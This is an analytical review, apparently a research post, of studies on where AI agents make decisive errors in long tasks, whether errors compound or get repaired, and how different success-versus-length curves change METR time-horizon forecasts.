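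Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one. Wang, Wen and colleagues have no figures for agreement between human annotators, but they compared the failure origins Claude identified with the decisive steps that people had marked in the 88 Who&When runs. The two matched exactly in 40 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. An earlier origin is compatible with the human label, because the two are defined differently. The agreement is weaker evidence because many of the runs were short, which makes chance agreement more likely. Two-thirds came from a system whose runs had a median of nine steps, and two steps picked at random from nine are within one step of each other 31% of the time.

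### Coding, customer service and web research

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by command-line coding agents using seven models from 2025. For each failed run, Claude drafted the labels and two people checked and finalized them. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the failed runs were beyond recovery by about step 12, and half showed a visible sign of failure by about step 16. The most common cause of decisive errors was an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer (31%), and another 15% came from neglecting a stated requirement.

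Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, found that critical errors often came in the middle or later part of a run. They annotated 400 failed customer-service runs, averaging 29 steps, and 86 failed software runs, averaging 120 steps. In both settings, agents usually gathered information before making the decision that caused the failure. In one airline task, the agent offered at step 25 of 49 to upgrade only the outbound flight, although its instructions required the same cabin class on every flight. That offer caused the payment failures that followed.

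| Phase of the critical error | Customer service | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 60.7% | 57.1% |
| Planning | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| Reading results | 13.5% | – |
| Taking action | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| Checking | 4.8% | 14.3% |

These figures are each phase's share of the errors, not its error rate, so they don't show which phase is riskiest. Reasoning may have the largest share simply because agents do so much of it.

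Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, divided 2,790 web-research runs into stretches of work, each with a single purpose. Language models proposed labels, which experts then reviewed. Errors appeared in 2.9% of stretches in which the agent retrieved information, 60.5% of those in which it chose between answers, and 51.8% of those in which it delivered the final answer.

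The study's definition of an error explains part of this contrast. It includes choosing an answer without enough support but excludes failed searches and tentative ideas, so retrieval steps can hardly be counted as errors. A final answer that repeats an earlier mistake also counts as a new error. The study's figures imply that about 51% of runs failed, so the error rate for final answers could largely reflect earlier mistakes.

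The position of the first error is more informative. In failed runs, first errors clustered near the beginning and near the end. A constant hazard rate would not produce a cluster at the end, so the risk in web research probably does rise when the agent settles on an answer. (In two of the simulated services behind Wan and colleagues' API chains, too, nearly every failure was in the final answer.)

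### Do the labels mark the right step?

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, located failures by experiment. They took a failed run on a software bug, restored the computer to its state at some step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates V(t), the chance of success after step t. The loss at step t is

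V(t − 1) − V(t)

and the losses over a failed run add up to the agent's initial chance of success. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to 0 in 32.

In 47 failed runs by one model, the largest loss came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 60 failed runs by a smaller model, the median was 27%. In 35 of the first model's 47 runs, the largest loss came at or before the agent's first edit. But in 30 of the 47, no single step accounted for half of the run's loss. For example, an agent may drift gradually from the usual solution path without any one decisive step.

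Four language models also labelled the first mistake in the 47 runs. At 66% of the steps they chose, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. A human annotator did little better, with no fall at five of the ten labels tested. The measured step is uncertain too, because in simulations based on the measured curves, the procedure found the exact step of the largest loss only 28% of the time. Shen and colleagues studied only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, so their results don't apply to tasks it always fails.

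Labelling could explain why Shen and colleagues found early failures in software tasks while Qi and colleagues found later ones. Edits made up 31% of the steps that the language models labelled but only 6% of the steps with the largest loss. A wrong idea is easiest to see once the agent writes it into the code, although the agent may have adopted it much earlier. Qi and colleagues required an explicit mistake backed by evidence, which favours later steps. Even with this requirement, no two of three annotators chose the same step in 24 of the 110 software runs first annotated. Qi and colleagues dropped those runs, so their published agreement figures leave out the hardest cases.

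### Why failed runs can't show which steps are risky

To estimate the hazard rate at step 10, an analyst has to count the runs that reached step 10 without a fatal error and find the share that made one there. The count has to include runs that later succeeded. Failed runs alone show only where the errors occurred, which can be misleading. If an agent has a constant 5% hazard rate on a 100-step task, half of its failed runs will have gone wrong by step 14.

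Survival analysis has a standard way to include the successful runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for a different event, the step at which an agent ends an episode by making a claim. The model is

ln(hₜ / (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + βX

where hₜ is the hazard rate at step t, X describes the model and the test conditions, β measures their effect, and αₜ is a separate constant for each step. A run in which the event never happens counts as event-free up to its last step. To study failures, an analyst would use the first fatal error as the event and test whether αₜ changes with t.

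The command-line study has enough data for a rough version of this test. Its published totals imply that successful runs averaged about 22 steps. If every task took 22 steps when nothing went wrong, and the hazard rate were constant, the observed failure rate of 66% would put the median decisive error at about step 8 or 9. The actual median was step 7. The calculation ignores differences between tasks, but it shows that a median this early can occur with little or no extra risk at the start.

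Another problem is that failing can make a run longer, which lowers an error's position when it is expressed as a percentage of the run. Zhao and colleagues found that 82% of failed runs carried on after the point of no return. Agents that kept repairing the wrong problem took a median of 21 further steps. Step 7 is 26% of the way through a 27-step failed run but 32% of the way through a 22-step successful one. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark.

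Task difficulty also contributes to this difference, since hard tasks take longer and fail more often. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 runs in which Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the link between length and failure reversed after they controlled for difficulty.

### What happens to the length curve?

Risk that varies over a run doesn't necessarily change the shape of the curve of success rate against task length. Suppose the first fifth of every task is three times as risky per step as the rest. A task twice as long then has twice as many risky steps and twice as many ordinary ones, so the success rate still falls exponentially with length.

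The shape changes if the risky phases occur once per task, whatever its length. Let c be the chance that an agent both reads the brief correctly and delivers its answer correctly, and let λ be the hazard rate at each of the n steps in between. Then

S(n) = c(1 − λ)ⁿ

The curve starts at c instead of 100% and falls exponentially. Doubling the number of steps lowers the success rate from S to S²/c, which is higher than the S² given by the product rule. The table uses a 10% risk of failure in reading the brief, another 10% in delivering the answer, and 0.5% at each step in between.

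| Steps in between | Success rate | With half the risk per step | With half the risk in reading and delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 79% | 86% |
| 50 | 63% | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 49% | 63% | 55% |
| 200 | 30% | 49% | 33% |
| 400 | 11% | 30% | 12% |

Better reading and delivery help most on short tasks, while lower risk per step helps most on long ones. If a better model reduces only the risk per step, failures in the one-off reading and delivery phases keep its success rate from rising above 81%, even on a short task.

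One-off risks shorten horizons especially at high success rates. In this example, the agent succeeds 50% of the time with 96 steps in between, but 80% of the time with only two. A one-off risk of 6% to 12% would be enough to explain why the 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. But if this explanation is right, agents should also fail 6% to 12% of very short tasks.

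The studies of failed runs don't show that one-off phases cause most failures. In the multi-agent runs, only 14 of 95 faults began when the team received its task or delivered its answer. In Shen and colleagues' software tasks, agents were set back most while exploring the code, and exploration probably takes more steps in larger tasks. If the risk from exploration grows in proportion to task length, the curve stays exponential. The late errors in web research are the best candidate for a one-off risk, because an agent usually chooses a final answer only once.

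## Does one error make the next more likely, and can agents recover?

Language models that answer without first reasoning make more mistakes when their context already contains mistakes. Agents also repair many of their errors, about half in the largest sample described below. Neither fact changes the success rate of a task that any single error ruins, but in most agent tasks some errors can be repaired.

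### A running sum with planted mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a model is given the plan and the knowledge it needs, so it can go wrong only in carrying out the steps. The prompt provides the knowledge in a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. The user provides the plan by naming a word at every turn, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result.

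The team first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Its hazard rate therefore averaged at least 4.5% per turn, even before any earlier error could have made another more likely.

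For later turns, the team checked whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the conversation went on. The decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate these effects, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any decline since the first turn comes from length. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises comes from the errors.

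Both effects appeared. When the history contained no errors, larger models lost less accuracy, and the very large Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But these models also became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose, and greater size did not reduce this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt also leads them to continue a pattern of mistakes.

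The experiment changed only the history, so it shows that earlier errors cause later ones. Studies of ordinary runs can rarely show this. The experiment doesn't show how much this effect adds to the error rate in practice, where the history contains only errors the model actually made.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning has trained these models to reason at length before answering, which may make them aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The software also removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may approach each turn afresh. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from making later ones more likely. Asking models to recheck their totals helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks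 soon filled its context. Keeping only the last few turns in context worked better, though that is possible only because the latest total contains everything the model needs.

Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one answer. Without it, none of the larger models tested could reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Under the product rule, GPT-5's result means an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition.

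To see whether contagion matters in more realistic tasks, the team read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household chores) resembled contagion, usually because the agent kept repeating a mistake. This is weak evidence of contagion, because an agent facing an obstacle it can't overcome would also repeat its mistakes.

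### Errors that the model carries forward

An error can make later results wrong without making new errors more likely. If a running total is 10 too high at turn 7, every later total will be 10 too high, even if the model does all the later additions correctly. Sinha and colleagues deliberately exclude these inherited errors from their scoring, but the errors matter to anyone who needs the right total.

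Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, isolated the effect of an inherited error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, had to number each record as it processed a ledger of 400. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 20 steps later. When every later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs.

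The hazard rate can also rise in runs that have been error-free so far. In the same ledger, the model had to flag records it had seen before, and its chance of making a first mistake at this rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Part of the rise came from the design, since records that repeat after 150 or 300 steps can appear only late, but the model also began to flag new records as repeats.

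Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models track budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100 turns. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions did not get harder. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the conversation, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. Şenol points out that the summary shortens the context, removes the model's earlier answers and supplies the right state at once, so the result doesn't identify the cause. Inherited errors alone would be enough to produce this drop, since a model that corrupted the state in 8.6% of turns and never repaired it would also fall from 60% to 10% in 20 turns.

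In a second experiment, Şenol revealed mathematics problems one piece at a time. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of them when its earlier replies stayed in context and 90% when it saw only the user's messages. The stronger Llama-4 Scout solved 85% and 96%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) calls this tendency "context pollution", in which models rely too heavily on their past replies and carry errors from them into later turns.

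However, planted errors often do no harm. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed one step in a model's reasoning and made the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases. The model corrected it in 26.9%, and in the other 45.3% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. These shares depend on how the cases are classified, and a simpler set of rules attributed wrong answers to the error in 43.0% of cases.

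Serval's and Şenol's results confirm that older and smaller models are vulnerable. Neither tested thinking models, so their results don't show whether the protection seen in Qwen3 extends to the models agents use in late 2026.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents sometimes get stuck repeating a command that doesn't work. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test stopped a simulated office task at a point where the model had to choose its next tool call. Gumaan measured the probability of a faulty call, then added that call and its error message to the record and measured again. Among four candidate calls, one of which was correct, the faulty call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. A model that always wrote its most likely text would have produced the faulty call word for word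 in 19% of tests after the failure, compared with none before it.

Most of the harm came from the text of the failed call, since 83% of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change their probability. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong eliminated nearly all exact repeats.

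When Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 tasks from start to finish, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated earlier ones. Blocking such repeats cut this to 8% but did not raise the agent's success rate, which stayed at 42%. Deleting each failed call from the record, to give the agent a clean start, raised the share of repeats to 80%. The deletion restored the situation that had produced the bad call, and a model that always chooses its most likely text will then make the same call again, though random sampling would add some variety.

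Within each family, the larger model copied less, and Gumaan warns against extending the results to models far larger than those tested. Among much larger models, getting stuck on a tool error seems to be a minor cause of failure. *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, examined 648 cases in which a model failed the same task three times. In 8.2% of those cases, the agent hit a tool error and never got past it.

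A whole failed attempt might contaminate the next one in the same way. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent that retries with its failed attempt still in context. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, independent attempts should have solved 98.6% of tasks within three tries, but the agent solved only 81.2%. Yang infers that contamination makes errors at each step 7.1 times as likely. But uneven task difficulty would produce the same gap. The 98.6% corresponds to a success rate of about 76% per attempt. If 18.8% of the tasks were impossible and each attempt at the others succeeded 93.5% of the time, the overall rate would still be about 76%, and three uncontaminated attempts would solve 81.2% of tasks.

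Clearing the context has little proven benefit for harder tasks. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how coding agents failed but did not help them succeed. Only one of the 40 attempts across both conditions succeeded, so the tasks were too hard to reveal a modest benefit.

### Drifting off the usual path

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used about 7,000 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use everyday and professional software, to test whether one error makes the next more likely. Lee counted a tool call as off-path if the tool appeared in half or fewer of the successful runs of that task by other model families. Within a run, one off-path call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path, against a baseline of 18.1%.

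Lee also compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, which holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed. Lee scored each run from 0 to 1 by how much the tools it had used overlapped with the usual ones.

| Share of the run completed | Successful runs' lead in overlap |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

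The first three differences are too small to distinguish from zero. Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting gradually, with each off-path call making another more likely, rather than through a single early mistake.

The 22.7-point excess could arise without one call causing the next. For example, an agent that decides to read several web pages will make several calls of the same kind in a row. Suppose a run consists of short stretches of work, each on or off the path independently of the one before. The excess then equals the chance that the next call belongs to the same stretch as the last, and stretches averaging only 1.3 calls would produce 22.7 points. The excess was also nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7), so it does little to explain why some runs fail.

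The late gap has a similar problem. Lee derives the usual path from successful runs, so it can include tools that an agent calls only when it finishes. In Lee's example, the usual tools fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. A run that fails for any reason may never reach the last two, so failure itself causes part of the gap. This would explain why more than half of the gap appears in the final quarter. Early gaps are also hard to detect, since no run has used many tools by then. In the same example, the failed run matched the successful one for five calls, left the path at the sixth and then made 32 more off-path calls, which looks very much like an early wrong turn.

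Runs of the same model on the same task can also differ from the start, for instance if one misreads the instructions. Lee found that the first tool an agent called did not predict success, but a misreading may not affect the first call. Runs that left the path early had lower overlap even before they left, which Lee took as a sign of continuous drift. However, until a run's first off-path call, its overlap depends only on how many of the usual tools it has used, and a run that leaves early has had less time to use them. Lee acknowledges that some hidden difference between runs could cause both higher overlap and success, and proposes an experiment that would steer some drifting runs back to the path and leave others alone.

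Gradual drift, if real, can coexist with early faults, such as those that Wang and colleagues traced to a median of 18% of the way through failed multi-agent runs. An agent that takes prices from the wrong spreadsheet column may use the same tools as one that takes them from the right column, until the results stop making sense. Lee's measure records the names of tools but not what the agent did with them, so it would miss the fault until the agent started using different tools. Shen and colleagues' restart experiments support a mixture of the two accounts, since the largest loss usually came early but was less than half of the total loss in most runs.

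### How often do agents repair their errors?

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used desktop programs and websites. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as repaired if the agent removed it or worked around it without outside help. Agents repaired 725 of the errors (52%).

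| Model and tasks | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The web figures aren't comparable with the others because the tasks and agent software differed. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still repaired 64.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%.

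Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web, although one took 78. Agents usually noticed an error within about a step, but the time they took to correct it varied more. In 172 cases, they repaired an error without any sign of having noticed it, for example by moving on from a pointless loop.

Of 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of those in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. Task difficulty could account for the whole gap between full repair and the rest, so these rates don't show that full repair makes success more likely. Suppose half the runs are on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and agents repair every error in five-sixths of the easy runs and one-sixth of the hard ones. If they complete 70% of the easy runs and 10% of the hard ones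 whether or not they repair their errors, the completion rate will be 60% for fully repaired runs and 20% for the rest.

Repair must make some difference, since some errors are fatal unless the agent fixes them. But the 20.6% shows that other errors were harmless, and the 40% of fully repaired runs that still failed must have had some other problem, such as an error the annotators missed or a lack of time. Partial repair could still be useful despite its low figure, since every run in that group has at least two errors, one of them unrepaired, while runs in the other groups may have just one. To measure the effect of repair, researchers would need to copy a run just after an error, correct the error in some copies, and compare how often the corrected and uncorrected copies succeed.

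Difficulty also makes it harder to tell whether agents learn from repairs. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. They may have reused their earlier solutions. But the first repair also shows that the agent could fix that type of error, so a higher rate would be likely even without learning.

Some errors persist because the agent's plan is faulty. In the 95 failed runs Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a problem in 31%, but no response fixed it. Restoring the agent to its state before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again, much as Gumaan's small models repeated a deleted call.

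### A model with repair

A three-state model shows how much repair can change the success rate. It adds failure to Miranda's two-state process of going off track and returning. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent could still repair) or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability a. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails for good with probability f, and otherwise stays contaminated. If C and D are the shares of runs that are clean and contaminated, then after one more step

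C′ = (1 − a)C + rD

D′ = aC + (1 − r − f)D

After the first few steps, the ratio of clean to contaminated runs settles down, and both shares shrink by the same factor at every step:

λ = ½ [2 − a − r − f + √((r + f − a)² + 4ar)]

The long-run loss per step is 1 − λ. With a 5% error rate and a 10% chance that a contaminated run fails, the loss is 1.1% if agents repair 30% of contaminated runs at each step and 2.9% if they repair 5%. The loss differs mainly because a contaminated run has probability f/(r + f) of failing before the agent repairs it, which is 25% in the first case and 67% in the second. The table gives the share of runs that succeed, counting only those that are clean at the end.

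| Steps in task | No repair | 5% repaired per step | 30% repaired per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 47% | 72% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 19% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 29% |

With repair, the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but the decline is still almost exactly exponential. Fitting the product rule to the last column would give an error rate of about 1.1% per step. An analyst might conclude from this that the agent rarely makes mistakes, but it makes one in every 20 clean steps.

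In the model, contagion acts on contaminated runs, where further errors make failure more likely or repair harder. If contagion raised the chance of failure per step from 10% to 20%, the long-run loss would rise from 1.1% to 1.9% with good repair and from 2.9% to 3.8% with poor repair.

The model treats all errors as equally repairable, which is probably wrong. Duan and colleagues found that agents repaired many errors within two or three steps but never repaired almost half of all errors. This suggests that agents can repair some errors easily and others not at all. If so, the share of errors they can't repair would matter more in long tasks than how quickly they repair the rest.

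Repair also affects the ability curve, because a better model may both make fewer errors and repair more of them. If a model repairs 30% of contaminated runs per step, its success rate halves about every 60 steps. Halving its error rate lengthens that interval to 116 steps, about as much as the product rule predicts. Also raising the repair rate to 60% lengthens it to 200. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them, so it left two-thirds fewer unrepaired errors per run.

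## How does success fall with task length, and what does that change in forecasts?

If an agent corrects its errors at a steady rate, its success rate still falls almost exactly exponentially as tasks get longer. The success rates METR measures fall more gradually than that. Two formulas fit METR's curve about equally well and give similar 50% horizons (the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time). But their predictions can differ roughly tenfold for the success rate on tasks that take weeks, or for the task length at which an agent reaches 99% reliability.

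### Three curves

In the formulas below, t is how long the task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon, so all three curves pass through 50% at t = h.

- Exponential: S(t) = 2^(−t/h)
- Weibull: S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)
- Logistic in log time: S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Ord's constant-hazard curve is an exponential with one parameter, h. The Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, adds a shape parameter κ. Its hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ−1). If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. The hazard rises with length if κ is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. With κ at 0.6, each doubling of length lowers the hazard rate by 24%. Doubling a task's length then raises the success rate to the power 1.5, instead of squaring it as the exponential does.

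The logistic is METR's curve in another form. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. When β is 1, the curve is the same as Hilton's hardest-step formula, and the hazard rate is 1/(h + t), where h is the 50% horizon. The hazard rate falls to half its initial value at t = h and keeps falling. When β is above 1, the hazard rate rises at first and then falls.

The choice between exponential and logistic curves also arises outside METR's data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the two on mathematical puzzles and notes that the logistic is more flexible but needs an extra parameter for every model.

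### Ord's change of view

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated the shape parameter at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR timed. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the shape parameter was below 1 for every model and changed little as models improved. Better models had a lower hazard rate at every task length, which stretches the curve.

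These results persuaded Ord in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. Every model's Weibull shape parameter was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. Ord found this more convincing than a better fit, since a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so can always fit at least as well. But the models all attempted the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If some of the suite's short tasks happen to be unusually hard for AI, the estimated shape parameter will be too low for every model.

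The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well. Ord reports that the logistic fits slightly better but leans towards the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data.

Claude Opus 4.5's results still puzzled Ord. The model had a very long 50% horizon for its time but only an average 80% horizon. A flatter curve would explain this, so Ord expected the curve's shape to be close to the human value. Instead, its shape was similar to that of other agents, and its scale was similar to the human one. Ord suggested that the data for any single model might be too noisy.

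METR's fitting method may have caused part of the discrepancy. Until March 2026 it penalized steep curves, which METR (2026) describes as a mistake that raised strong models' 50% horizons and lowered 80% horizons. Zhao later fitted curves to METR's original tasks with practically no such penalty, and Opus 4.5's slope was 1.00. The slopes of the five leading models range from 0.88 to 1.11, so Opus 4.5's curve is not unusual.

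### Longer tasks are different tasks

Every point on a length curve is a different task. The falling hazard rate therefore comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run goes on. That conclusion requires assuming that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a ten-hour task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Analysts can't test it with METR's data, which never include the same task at two lengths.

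Even if the assumption is true, differences between tasks can hide what happens within them. Zhao proves that a fitted Weibull shape is only a lower limit on the shape within each task. With the right spread of difficulty between tasks, a fitted shape of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own shape is 0.6 or any higher number. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate (a shape of 1), but the rates varied so much between tasks that the pooled fit gave a shape of 0.53. The pooled hazard rate could even fall over time while agents become less reliable as every run goes on.

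The human shape of 0.37 has the same weakness, because it pools people of different skill.

### Predictions from one 50% horizon

The shape of the success curve has a large effect on extrapolations, whatever causes it. The curves in the table all have the same 50% horizon, with a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 and a logistic slope of 1.

| | Exponential | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
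| Success at 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Success at 4 times | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success at 10 times | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/3 | 1/6.6 | 1/4 |
| 99% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/99 |
| 99.9% horizon | 1/693 | 1/54,000 | 1/999 |

For the Weibull curve, 4^0.6 is 2.30, so success at t = 4h is 2^(−2.30), or 20%. At the 99% horizon, S(t) = 0.99, so (t/h)^0.6 = log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145. Raising 0.0145 to the power 1/0.6 gives t/h = 1/1,160.

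For the same 50% horizon, a flatter curve therefore means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon, but high reliability only on shorter tasks. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about what leading models have reached, would complete a four-week task 6% of the time if its curve is exponential and 20% of the time if it is logistic or Weibull. But it would reach 99% reliability on tasks of up to 35 minutes with the exponential curve, 24 minutes with the logistic and only two minutes with the Weibull.

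Part of the gap between the Weibull and logistic curves in the table comes from their different 80% horizons, which METR can measure. The next table shows the gap that remains when both curves have the same 50% and 80% horizons. It uses the two ends of the range that Kwa and colleagues found, in which the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

| 80% horizon | Curve | 99% horizon | Success at 10 times the 50% horizon |
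|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 of the 50% horizon | Logistic, β = 1 | 1/99 | 9% |
| 1/4 | Weibull, κ = 0.82 | 1/177 | 1% |
| 1/6 | Logistic, β = 0.77 | 1/380 | 14% |
| 1/6 | Weibull, κ = 0.63 | 1/810 | 5% |

The curves' 99% horizons now differ by a factor of only about two. Ord cites a factor of 20 from Hamilton's fits, so those fits must also have disagreed substantially at 80%. An accurate 80% horizon would therefore remove much of the uncertainty about the 99% horizon, as long as one of these formulas holds for short tasks. It would help less with very long tasks, where the curves still differ by a factor of three to nine.

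### What failures on easy tasks do to a fit

METR's existing data can't settle which formula is right. In March 2026, METR compared its standard logistic with eleven alternatives, including the Weibull, and tested how well most of them predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic with one slope for all models did best, and the Weibull and the standard logistic did about equally well. For Claude Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable methods changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

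Much of this variation comes from rare failures on very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost exactly 100% success on such tasks, so even a few failures make it fit badly. Fitting therefore flattens the whole curve, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by counting every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its results, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

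A model that improves on tasks it usually fails can also end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the logistic curve has only two parameters. METR (2026) acknowledged this in a January note on the method's limitations.

Rankings of models can also depend on the fitted slopes. Zhao's estimates for METR's enlarged suite give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 664 minutes and Gemini 3 Pro 218 minutes. But Opus 4.6 has the flatter curve, so their 80% horizons are close, at about 67 and 55 minutes. At 99%, the same formulas give 20 seconds for Opus 4.6 and more than two minutes for Gemini 3 Pro. This reversal is weak evidence that Gemini is more reliable, because the single-slope logistic predicted new tasks best, which suggests that much of the difference between fitted slopes is noise.

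A run of failures in the middle of the range of task lengths can also distort a fit. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, even though it succeeded at about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours. The model had failed every task between two and four hours. None of the three formulas allows such a sudden drop, so the fitted logistic curve underestimated success on shorter tasks.

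### How many easy tasks would settle the question?

The number of tasks needed to tell the curves apart depends on how similar the curves are. With the parameters in the first table, an agent attempting tasks a hundredth as long as its 50% horizon fails 4.3% of them if the Weibull is right and 1.0% if the logistic is right. About 120 independent tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If the curves also have the same 80% horizon, a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, the failure rates become 1.6% and 1.0%, and the same test would take about 2,500 tasks.

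Measuring stricter reliability takes far more trials. At a failure rate of 0.01%, even 10,000 to 20,000 trials would produce only one or two failures on average, too few to distinguish one curve from another.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contains. Running a few tasks many times would not replace new ones. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible because of errors in their instructions or grading, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

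A one-off risk of 2%, such as misreading the brief, would have the same effect. Neither the Weibull nor the logistic allows for such a risk, because both approach 100% success as task length approaches zero. One of METR's eleven alternatives allows for it by multiplying the logistic by 0.995, a figure loosely inspired by research on how often people fail at trivial tasks.

### What METR's suite can still measure

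Data on long tasks are also scarce. METR reported that when it enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, The Decoder reported, and none takes more than 30 hours.

As a result, estimates for the strongest models became very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because researchers had guessed how long many of the long tasks would take humans. METR warned about figures above 16 hours because there were too few long tasks.

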